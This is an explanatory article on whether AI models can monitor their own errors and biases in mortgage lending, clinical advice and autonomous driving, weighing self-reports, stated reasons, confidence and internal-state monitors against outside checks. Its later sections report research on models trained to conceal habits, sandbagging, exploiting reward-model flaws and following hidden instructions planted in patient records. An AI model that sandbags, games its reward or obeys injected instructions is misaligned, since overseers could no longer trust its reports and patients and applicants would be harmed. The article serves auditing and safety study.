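# Using AI models to monitor themselves in finance, healthcare and autonomous driving

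## What it means for a model to monitor itself

Self-monitoring means using a model's own reports, explanations, confidence or internal states to catch its mistakes and biases. Researchers and engineers have proposed it for models that help to approve loans, advise clinicians and steer cars. An outside check instead uses only inputs, outputs, fixed rules or a separate system, without relying on the model's account of itself. Supporters of self-monitoring hope that a model contains information about its own failures that outsiders cannot see. Critics reply that a model's flaws may well affect its account of itself too.

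How much a check can do depends on the decision, and above all on how much time there is before someone acts on a bad output.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a mortgage applicant's income, the loan's size and purpose, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and two facts about the neighbourhood. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, pick reasons from a standard list of nine. A denial is bad if the applicant meets the lender's standards or would have been approved in a whiter neighbourhood. It takes effect when the lender notifies the applicant. In the United States, the lender has 30 days to do that once the application is complete, and notice counts from when the lender delivers or mails it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A check can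 therefore take days if the lender holds the letter, but it may have only seconds if the lender sends denials automatically.

A clinic has no such fixed period. Suppose a doctor describes a patient with chest pain and the assistant suggests acid reflux, but the patient is having a heart attack. The suggestion does harm only when the doctor acts on it by sending the patient home or skipping a test, which could be a minute later in an emergency department or days later for a routine referral. Even an accurate suggestion can be bad if it omits the dangerous condition that the doctor should rule out first.

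Driving leaves far less room to catch a bad output, because the output takes effect as soon as the car starts to follow the planned path. A driving vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, turns camera images into that path, often with a written reason. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies one such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which produces a short reason and a path for the next 6.4 seconds at every planning step. For example, the reason might be to change to the left lane because traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap. The output is bad if the gap does not exist, or if the path does something other than change lane. One path that the paper's monitor flags turns left into the curb.

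The points on such a path lie a tenth of a second apart. If the car is already following the path, it passes ten points during a one-second check, or about 14 metres at 50 km/h. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that a full pass through an earlier NVIDIA model took 99 milliseconds in road tests. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera to path for the compact Alpamayo 2 Edge. A check on the car has to be similarly fast, or the car needs a safe action to take while it waits.

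### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the released code of a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving. Because this VLA contains a fairly ordinary language model, the paper's account applies to language models in general.

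The program turns each input token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through this model's 36 processing layers, and each layer recalculates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

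Those lists of numbers are the model's internal activity. Anybody who runs the model can save them all, but they have no labels, and no single number stands for "this applicant's debts". A lender that rents a model over the internet may get only the text the model produces.

A model generates text about itself the same way it generates any other text. If a loan officer asks why the model denied a loan, it generates a likely continuation of the conversation rather than consulting a log of its decision. The program keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, so the answer could draw on whatever produced the denial, but nothing guarantees that it does.

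A driving VLA adds a vision encoder before the language part and an action decoder after it. The vision encoder converts images into the same kind of number lists. Alpamayo 1 takes the four latest frames from each of four cameras, along with the car's own motion over the past 1.6 seconds. The language part then writes its reason, usually in 11 to 20 tokens. Finally, the action decoder starts from a random sequence of 64 accelerations and curvatures and refines it ten times to produce a drivable path.

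The action decoder refines the path using numbers that the language part stored while processing the images, the instructions and the reason together. It does not read the written reason itself. The reason can therefore influence the path, but so can something in the images that the reason doesn't mention.

Writing the reason also takes time. Jeon and colleagues ran the released code on a desktop machine and measured about four seconds per plan, at roughly ten tokens a second, so writing the reason took one to two of those seconds. This helps explain why Alpamayo 2 Edge generates reasons only when needed. At some planning steps it therefore writes no reason for a monitor to check.

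### The four signals

A self-monitor can draw on four kinds of signal, and the mortgage case can supply all of them.

**Self-report** is a model's statement about its own behaviour, state or mistakes. After the denial, the lender asks whether the make-up of the neighbourhood affected the decision, and the model answers that it did not. This answer is useful only if the model can introspect, meaning that it can report on its internal states by drawing on those states. A correct answer does not prove introspection, since a model could guess from how similar models tend to behave. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with other models' predictions of it. In one task, the model must name a particular word, such as the fifth, of an answer it has not yet written, without drafting the answer first. A model that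 consistently predicts its own behaviour better than other models do seems to have privileged access, which is information about itself that an observer of its inputs lacks.

**Stated reasons** are the explanation a model gives for a particular decision, here "debt-to-income ratio" and "collateral". A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, such as a paragraph that works through the applicant's ratios and arrives at a denial. Because this text comes before the answer, it becomes part of the input to the answer and can change it. Agarwal and colleagues asked for the decision on one line and the reasons on the next, so the reason codes in their experiment could not have influenced the decision. This is a problem for a lender because the CFPB commentary requires the reasons in a denial notice to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered,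 not just to sound sensible.

**Stated confidence.** The model also reports 70% confidence that the application fails the lender's standards, and the lender sends every denial below 80% to a human underwriter. Car engineers have long worked with a similar signal, the confidence value that neural networks output with each decision when detecting pedestrians and vehicles. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman warn in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that the raw values may be unrealistic. Engineers therefore rescale them, or run several models and measure how much they agree.

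**Internal activity.** An internal-state monitor is a separate small program that reads the numbers the model computes internally and predicts a failure. The lender could build one by running thousands of old applications twice, changing only the neighbourhood, and recording which denials flipped. It would then train the program to recognise the internal activity that accompanies a flip. If the program gave a new application a score of, say, 0.7, the lender would hold the decision letter. The monitor doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, so a misleading explanation cannot affect it directly. But this method requires access to the model's internals and many known failures. Agarwal and colleagues list such programs as future work for mortgage models, as a way to find out why the models link neighbourhoods to credit risk.

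In car engineering, "introspection" means detecting a perception system's errors at run time. Yatbaz and colleagues include detectors that read raw sensor data, the network's intermediate results, its final output or some mixture of these. The term causes some confusion because a detector that looks only at the camera image is an outside check on the network.

### Single errors and patterns across cases

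A lender can check each denial before the letter goes out, or review a year's denials afterwards. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) makes roughly this distinction between monitoring and auditing. A runtime monitor works while the system is running and can stop or change an output. An audit systematically examines a model's behaviour, either before deployment or from records afterwards.

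Any monitor can also be used to audit logs, because an auditor can replay the record and call the monitor at each step. Some of the paper's monitors also look ahead. They sample several possible next outputs from the model, count how many would break a rule (such as no transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation), and step in if the share is too high. They can then make the model try again, add a reminder to the prompt, or switch to a safer model. All of these monitors are outside checks in their basic design, because they use only inputs and outputs.

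In a car, the alarm has to lead to a physical action. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a handover to the driver at Level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take the wheel. At Level 4, where a driver may not be available to take over, the alarm triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

The distinction between error and bias matters more for what a monitor can catch. An error is visible in a single case. In the mortgage audit, for example, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, often gave "credit history" as a reason for denial, even though the applications contained no credit information.

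A bias is a pattern across many cases, so it can't be seen in a single file. The same model judged two versions of each Georgia application, one placing the applicant's home in a majority-Black area and the other in a majority-White area. Among the applications it denied in both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of the majority-Black versions and 45.9% of the majority-White versions. Each citation is an error, and the gap of nearly seven percentage points between the two rates is a bias.

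For the same reason, one loan decision cannot show a disparity. If the model denies an applicant with heavy debts in a majority-Hispanic area, it might have denied the same applicant anywhere. To find out whether the neighbourhood mattered, the lender has to run the application again with a different one. If the decision changes, the neighbourhood affected it, which is a good reason to hold the denial letter. But one changed decision still doesn't show a disparity, because other applications may change in the opposite direction, and a borderline application might change after almost any small edit.

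Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 such pairs and tested whether one of the two kinds of flip outnumbered the other by more than chance would explain. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from majority-Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 34.0% of applications with the same finances from matched majority-White areas.

That is a large gap, but a little of it could come from income. The swap changes both the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, and the incomes were closely but not perfectly matched. The files also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full application. All four models were small, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

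A runtime monitor that checks one decision at a time is therefore suited to finding errors. To find bias, it would have to keep running totals across many decisions, as an audit does.

### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. It raises 205 alarms, and 84 of them point to real failures. The first three examples below use these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
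|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of real failures that the monitor does not flag | 16 of 100 failures get through: 16% |
| False alarm rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the monitor flags | 121 of 900 acceptable outputs set it off: 13% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that point to a real failure | 84 of 205 alarms: 41% |
| AUROC | Chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Failures score 0.9 and 0.4, successes 0.6 and 0.1; the failure scores higher in 3 of 4 pairings: 0.75 |
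| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right | Of 100 answers at "80% sure", 60 are right: overconfident by 20 points |
| Faithfulness | Degree to which an explanation names the factors that really determined the decision | A change of neighbourhood flips 50 denials, and the stated reasons mention the neighbourhood in 5: 10% |
| Counterfactual pair | Two inputs that differ only in one factor, which test whether that factor changes the output | The same applicant in an area with an 80% minority population, then in one with 15% |

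The error rates in the example are realistic. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a miss rate of 16.4% and a false alarm rate of 13.4% for a monitor that looks for incorrect statements in the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, such as whether it has grasped an object. In the example, more than half of the alarms from a monitor with those rates are false, because precision depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor.

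Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more failures but also stops more good outputs, so the miss rate falls and the false alarm rate rises. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing monitors. However, a hospital cannot use AUROC alone to work out how many failures its monitor will miss at the threshold it has chosen.

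A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate. For example, a clinical assistant that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 60% confidence. But its confidence is useless for identifying wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure because nobody has a list of the factors that determined a decision. Researchers have to change something and observe the effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes tests on four driving VLAs in which researchers edited the models' written reasons and removed objects from the camera images. The models could revise their reasons when the scene changed, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new reason, so a reason can suit the scene without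 explaining the car's path.

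## Three views on how to catch errors before they take effect

Researchers and engineers disagree about how to tell when a model is about to do harm. Some would ask the model, some would examine its internal activity, and others would rely on outside checks. Most advocates of one approach admit it has serious weaknesses, and quite a few use more than one.

### Ask the model

An auditor who tests a model for bad habits must guess which inputs trigger them. If a model introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling, a thousand tests on other tasks would miss the habit, but the auditor could discover it by asking the model a single question, provided the model answered accurately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have habits like this one. They start from the premise that audits would be far easier if models could describe their own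 behaviour in plain language.

Asking a model about itself can only work if the model has privileged access to its internal states and its answers draw on that access. If both conditions held reliably, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), people could learn about models' beliefs, goals and uncertainties by asking, without having to reverse-engineer the models. Asking is also easy, even for a lender without access to a model's internals. Jack Lindsey, who led research on introspection at the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the idea is "really appealing because it's something anyone can do".

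The same people warn against relying on the answers yet. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models "often produce unreliable self-reports", so they train an add-on to improve the reports. Lindsey was blunter in the VentureBeat interview and said "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning".

A more modest use of a model's words doesn't require introspection. Engineers usually check a system against a specification, a statement of what it should do, but nobody can write one in advance for every traffic scene. Yu and colleagues therefore propose treating a driving VLA's written reason as a "candidate specification" for the path that comes with it. If the reason describes a lane change and the path goes into the curb, at least one of the two is wrong, whether or not the reason influenced the path.

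Yu and colleagues set two conditions: the reason has to be reliable, and a monitor has to be able to compare it with the path. A reason is reliable if the facts it cites are visible in the scene, the manoeuvre is safe, and the facts justify the manoeuvre. For example, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" fails if that vehicle is in the next lane. Human annotators made these judgements in the study, but a car on the road would have to make them automatically. Yu and colleagues also caution that "inconsistency alone is not a complete safety monitor". If the model overlooks a pedestrian, its reason and its path may still agree.

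In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a mortgage model to explain itself before deciding. They worried that a model that decides first and explains afterwards would produce "fluent but unfaithful rationales". Their model writes out its reasoning, then a short explanation, then approves or denies the loan. Training rewards the whole sequence when the decision matches the one on record. A second set of adjustable parameters changes the tone for applicants and is meant to leave the decision rule unchanged. The workflow they describe still leaves the final decision to a loan officer.

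Putting the explanation first allows it to shape the decision but doesn't guarantee that it will. The correctness reward depends only on the decision, so it is the same whether the explanation before a correct decision is true or false. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the lender actually did. If some lenders discriminated, the training rewards a model for doing the same and attaching a respectable explanation. Loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's, but they were judging whether the explanations looked sound, not whether they described how the model reached its decisions.

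*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A separate calculation ranks the factors behind a credit decision, and the language model turns the ranking into prose. The paper recommends language models as "narrative interfaces" to rankings that an auditor can check, not as replacements for the methods that produce them.

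Proposals in medicine focus on the model's confidence in its diagnosis. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a framework developed by a group led by Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and researcher. One module makes the model assess its own certainty. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses, flags the mismatch, and requests a specific test or recommends a specialist. In the chest-pain case, it might note that the patient's heart rhythm hasn't been recorded and not suggest acid reflux until it has.

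The argument for having AI systems catch their own errors is that clinicians are badly placed to do it. MIT News reports that intensive-care doctors have deferred to AI systems that seemed reliable, even against their own intuition. Disagreeing with a fluent recommendation takes effort, especially on a busy shift. One advocate told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the system should be responsible for making uncertainty visible, so that clinicians don't have to keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain. Written reasoning gives doctors something else to check. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* compares DeepSeek R1's reasoning, as written in its chain of thought, with that of medical experts.

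Ricky Sethi, a computer scientist at Fitchburg State University, makes the proposal for all three sectors at once in Live Science's *Giving AI the ability to monitor its own thought process*. Sethi's framework gives a language model five running measures:

- how emotionally charged the content is
- how confident the model is that its response is correct
- how closely the situation resembles earlier ones
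- how much the information conflicts
- how much is at stake

If confidence is too low or conflict is too high, the system switches from a quick answer to slower deliberation, in which several models take roles such as critic and expert. But the five numbers come from the model's own assessments, so they can't be more accurate than those assessments. Sethi describes extensive testing as the next phase.

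### Read the model's internal states

Car engineers wanted vehicles to assess their own performance well before anyone put a language model in one. At Level 4 automation no driver is watching, so the vehicle must itself detect a failed sensor or weakened brakes. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) traces this demand to the engineer Markus Maurer, who held that if no human supervises a car, its functions must supply measures of their own quality while it drives.

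Nolte and colleagues later proposed using capability graphs to work out where those measures should go. The graphs break a task into the abilities it requires and attach safety requirements and measures to each. Companies also took up the idea. The robotaxi developer Zoox introduced a "robot monitor" to track the vehicle's overall health across hardware and software, detect faults and coordinate the backup systems. Schubert and colleagues report similar principles at Waymo.

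Their example shows why this is harder for perception than for brakes. A car approaches a crosswalk, and the safety engineers want to know the probability that it has missed a pedestrian. The car can't measure this directly, because it would have to know about the pedestrian it missed, so engineers use substitutes. They can compare several versions of the detection network, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its output varies. They can also record the time of day, the weather and the car's speed, all of which affect how well it sees. Each substitute is useful only to the extent that it rises when the car misses people. If every version of the network misses the same pedestrian, the versions agree and the substitute stays low.

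In that engineering tradition, self-assessment covers everything from tyres to software, but the argument for language models is narrower. A model's internal activity contains far more information than its answer, and some of that extra information may concern difficulty, bias or outside interference. If failures leave a regular pattern in the activity, an internal-state monitor can learn to recognise it.

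Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) make this case for hospitals in *What the model knows but does not say*. They focus on hidden instructions in a patient's record, such as one that makes a model leave the diagnoses out of a summary. The summary still reads well, so a doctor who sees nothing else can't tell that anything is missing. Most existing defences filter the input, add protections around the model or retrain it. They write that none of these defences examines the model while it runs, "yet that is exactly where the signal is".

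Most internal-state monitors produce only a score for one kind of failure. Hauke and colleagues instead use a translator, a second model that turns internal activity into short descriptions in English. Its developers trained it together with a third model, which had to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, so the description had to contain real information about it. A general-purpose language model then reads the descriptions, without seeing the patient's record, and decides whether something has interfered with the summary. Clinicians can read the descriptions too, which is useful in a hospital.

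They propose this as "a second line of defence" that would flag suspicious outputs for human review before they reach patient care. It caught most of the manipulations they tried but largely missed one of the most effective at steering the model. They warn that the descriptions may partly reflect what the translator has learned rather than what is happening in the monitored model, and that nobody has yet tested the method against an attack designed to evade it.

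There is another gap between this work and everyday clinical use. A planted instruction gives the model something extra to process, so it may well leave a trace, but an ordinary mistake may not. If a model has learned the wrong association between a symptom and a disease, its internal activity could look much the same as when it is right.

### Check from outside

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes building models that people can understand from the start. A black box is a model whose calculations are too complicated for people to follow, or which its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explaining a black box after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

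Part of the argument is that a simpler description used to explain a complicated model must be wrong about how the model works in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. A loan officer reading the explanation can't tell whether this applicant is one of those cases. A scorecard that adds and subtracts points for income, debts and loan size needs no separate explanation, and the officer can see a mistaken entry or an unreasonable weight before the letter goes out.

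*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial by Rudin and David Carlson, notes that the field developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a few errors hardly matter. In a high-stakes decision, a single error may be too many. Rudin and Carlson therefore oppose using black boxes for such decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and they doubt that it ever is. They argue that developers should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and they criticize most developers for never trying.

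Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also distrust explanations, but they would accept a well-tested black box that Rudin would try to replace. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) argues that existing explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. A heat map, for example, can show that a model relied on one region of a chest X-ray without showing what in that region mattered. The doctor may then assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating a model's performance, including at outside institutions, and warn against requiring explainability.

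Banks have built outside checking into their organisation. The business unit that uses a model is responsible for it, separate risk and compliance staff challenge it, and internal auditors who report to the board examine both. Regulatory guidance therefore expects traceable inputs and outputs and documentation that an independent party can understand, as *Auditable by Construction* (2026) notes. On this principle, a credit model's explanation of why it denied an application counts as a statement from the business unit, so it can't replace the challenge from risk and compliance staff, even if it is true and useful.

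#### Rules for a sequence of actions

A check can also be a fixed rule that a program applies. Alamdari and colleagues' monitors are based on TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a method that handles rules about order and timing, such as a shop's rule not to ship a product before it has confirmed payment. A lender that lets an AI agent process mortgages could set a similar rule that no money goes out until an underwriter has signed.

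1. Someone writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The lender's rule becomes "(not *release*) until *signed*".
2. After each step by the agent, a component called the labeller reads the inputs and outputs so far and lists which of the rule's terms are now true. It could be a few lines of code that query the payment system, or a language model that reads emails.
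3. TRAC rewrites the rule into whatever must still hold from the next step onwards. If the agent has only read the application, the rule stays as it was. If the underwriter has signed, it becomes "true". If the agent has released the money first, it becomes "false".
4. TRAC reports one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. It also keeps a "witness", a record of the steps at which the remaining rule changed, with the inputs, outputs and labels at each, so that a reviewer can see exactly where the agent went wrong.

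Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are sound. If TRAC reports a violation, nothing the agent does afterwards could make the sequence comply. But the proof assumes that the labeller never applies a wrong label or leaves out a relevant one. If a language model does the labelling and mistakes "I'll sign tomorrow" for a signature, TRAC will allow the money to be sent, even though it applies the logic correctly.

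An alternative is to give another language model the whole log and ask it to find the violations. In the paper's experiments, language models did worse at this when the relevant events were further apart and there were more rules. Small models that only labelled events, with TRAC doing the logic, matched or beat much larger models that judged the entire log. The test tasks were truck deliveries, a cooking game and simulated science experiments, so the results support splitting the work this way but don't show how well it would work at a bank.

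The choice of rule matters as much as the logic. A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule that a valid invoice must *eventually* lead to payment, because the payment could still come later. To catch late payments, the bank has to add a deadline to the rule. Bias is even harder to catch, because checking a rule about it would require both a real case and its counterfactual, and an ordinary log contains only the real case.

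#### Limits on a car's motion

For driving, the rules can come from mechanics. Yu and colleagues cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an example of a safety envelope, a set of formal limits on speed, distance and acceleration that a planned path must stay within. The limit on following distance is meant to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the car behind covers about 7 metres in the half second it needs to respond. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 24 metres to stop, or 31 in total. If the car ahead brakes twice as hard, it stops in 12 metres. The gap therefore has to be at least 19 metres, and larger if the car behind might still be speeding up when the emergency begins.

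A monitor can apply this calculation to every path a driving VLA produces and brake when a path would make the gap too small, whatever reason the VLA gave for it. The calculation takes almost no time, which suits a car better than waiting for a language model to write a verdict. But its assumptions have to be right, and a wet road may reduce the braking that the car can achieve. The monitor also needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from an AI perception system, so it won't leave room for a pedestrian that the system misses.

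### What the advocates reply to one another

Critics of asking the model point out that its confidence may stay high when it should fall. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, found that four fairly small models reported at least 95% confidence as they made their first error in a maths problem. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also reports high confidence in unsafe medical answers. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) concludes that a system can't safely help decide where a patient goes next if its certainty doesn't reflect missing information, new evidence and clinical stakes.

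Lindsey responds that nobody has tried very hard yet to make models introspect. He told VentureBeat that developers could train models to do it and might reach "a whole different level". Such training would help if it made the models' reports more accurate, but it would do harm if it only made them more convincing. In lending, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an explanation with no basis in the evidence can be "more persuasive than the correct one, not less".

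Reading the model's internals avoids that danger, but it produces a score without a reason. A lender can't just put a score of 0.7 in a denial notice, and a doctor who sees that score doesn't know which part of the diagnosis to check. Translating the internal activity into English addresses this, but it again relies on a language model that writes plausible text. Someone persuaded by Rudin would object to the whole approach because it adds a second model that people can't understand. A monitor may also miss new kinds of failure if it learns from past ones.

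Lenders object to Rudin's case for interpretable models because combinations of many decision trees now lead the credit-scoring benchmarks. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, their advantage over simple interpretable models is large enough that institutions won't give it up. This is a good reason to keep some black boxes in lending, but a weak argument for using language models there. The specially trained mortgage model of Cheng and colleagues comfortably beat GPT-5 but only approached the accuracy of strong tree-based models. Language models make more sense where the input is free text or a stream of camera images, which a scorecard can't read, but Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

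Critics object that fixed rules catch only what somebody thought to forbid. A rule can require a human signature or a 19-metre gap, but it is much harder to write one that detects when "acid reflux" is the wrong answer for this patient. If hospitals could write such rules for every disease, they would hardly need the model. Advocates of self-monitoring hope it will catch errors in these cases, where no outsider has a ready standard but the model may contain some sign of trouble.

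### Combining the approaches

A lender or hospital can use more than one of these approaches. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asks language models to explain their credit predictions, then checks each explanation against SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. If a model cites income but SHAP estimates that income had little effect, a reviewer can investigate that discrepancy. SHAP is itself an approximation, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

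A car could likewise compare its vision-language-action (VLA) model's stated reason with the path the model plans, while enforcing a safety envelope and keeping the older checks on its sensors and brakes.

When self-monitoring is combined with outside checks, the sensible rule is to let a self-report raise an alarm but never clear one. If a clinical assistant reports doubt about its diagnosis while every outside check passes, holding the output for a doctor delays it only a little. But if the assistant reports no problem while an outside check fails, and its report can cancel the alarm, then adding self-monitoring has made the hospital's protection worse. Under the sensible rule, self-monitoring can't increase the number of missed failures, provided that people don't relax the other checks because of it. It can still produce so many false alarms that doctors stop paying attention.

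Agreement between several models may not add an independent check. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* warns that such agreement can give a false sense of reliability, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### The factual questions

Much of this dispute is about facts that experiments can establish:

- **Does a model's account of itself depend on what happens inside it?** If it would give the same account regardless, asking can reveal no more than a good guess by an outsider.
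- **Do internal signals reveal ordinary errors that a careful reader of the input and output would miss?** Catching planted instructions is encouraging, but most wrong diagnoses have no attacker behind them.
- **Do stated reasons and confidence change when a decision is biased or wrong?** A lender learns nothing from a model that cites "debt-to-income ratio" both when debts caused the denial and when the neighbourhood did.
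- **When a driving model plans something dangerous, how often does its stated reason describe a different manoeuvre?** A comparison can catch only those cases.
- **How often do a model and its monitor fail on the same cases?** A monitor with an impressive average adds little if it goes quiet whenever the other checks do.
- **How much accuracy would an interpretable model cost in each sector?** Rudin expects that careful developers could often avoid any loss, while many lenders have already decided that the loss is too great.

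## Whether a model's account of itself reflects what happens inside it

A correct self-report doesn't prove introspection. A chatbot may say that it is a language model only because its training taught it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a description to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must also run through the model's internal activity. A model that rereads its own strange answer and concludes that something went wrong doesn't meet this requirement, because any other reader could reach the same conclusion from the text.

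How well models meet this standard depends on whether they are describing a habit learned in training, their current state, or their reason for a particular decision.

### Reports of learned behaviour

Models are poor at identifying some very basic facts about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally include this information. They correctly identified their family but not their tier or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model, estimated similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability. Letting models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates.

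This was a quick experiment, but Variengien's explanation is plausible: a model's description of itself may depend more on what people wrote about earlier models than on its own behaviour. If so, a lending model that describes itself as even-handed may just be repeating what people tend to write about such systems.

Shenoy and colleagues try to improve on this with an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own habits. They train it as follows:

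1. They take an open model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and make hundreds of copies. They train each copy a little further so that it picks up a known habit. One copy always chooses the cheapest home on offer, and another downplays fire risks.
2. They clean the training examples for these copies. For several kinds of habit, for example, they remove text that names the habit, so that the copy sees only the behaviour and not a description it could repeat.
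3. They attach the same adapter to every copy and ask general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual with certain types of prompt. Training changes the adapter, and nothing else, until the answers match the known habits.
4. They try the adapter on copies they had held back. Another language model scores each answer for accuracy from 1 to 10, and a second round of training teaches the adapter to prefer accurate answers to invented ones.
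5. An auditor can then attach the finished adapter to a new model built from the same original and ask it the same kind of question.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning habits, such as quietly promoting a country's interests. Its developers also trained each model not to admit its habit. An AI agent investigated each model with one auditing tool and then made ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, which doesn't need access to a model's internals, and 44% with the best tool that reads them. The adapter's six-point lead is real but small for a method that requires hundreds of specially trained models.

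In a harder case, researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The trained model had 52 habits that all served this aim. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but none mentioned the aim. A bank relying on these answers could correct the 16 habits and leave their common cause in place.

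The adapter also makes the model report habits it doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to hide some of their abilities, which is called sandbagging. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging.

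At those rates, an auditor who collected one answer from each of 1,000 models, 100 of them sandbagging, would get 33 real alarms and 142 false ones. The auditor could get more reliable results by asking each model many questions and comparing the rates, but would first have to know how often a model that is not sandbagging raises the alarm.

The adapter is mostly for finding behaviour that someone added to a known original model, but a bank that buys a model is likely to care just as much about biases that were there from the start. To test whether an adapter can reveal these too, Shenoy and colleagues took a model that already had a hidden habit, treated it as the original and trained a new adapter on copies of it. They did this for two habits, which the models described in 22% and 26% of answers when the habits were added later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there from the start.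 For a bank or hospital, this drop may be the most worrying result. The lower rates are still above the 0% for these models without an adapter, but reports of habits that don't exist are also especially common when the adapter runs on an original model.

There is decent evidence that the reports draw on real information inside the model. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. One list can't hold the descriptions of hundreds of different habits, so the models must already have contained much of the information.

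But the reports also depend on what the adapter has learned to expect. Adding copies with harmless habits to the training set cut correct reports of certain harmful habits in AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect the harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm, which would make its reports partly guesses about what kind of habit is likely.

#### Questions about a single decision

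A lender could ask a model whether a different neighbourhood would have changed a loan denial, without needing a complete list of the model's habits. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes questions of this form. The researchers run a model several times each on a prompt and an edited version, and record whether its most common answer changes. Separately, they show the model both prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer.

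Recent models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. In one maths problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models saw the edited prompt and predicted that the statement would make no difference. In a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use at least one function from a list of common ones, but only one of its five samples did.

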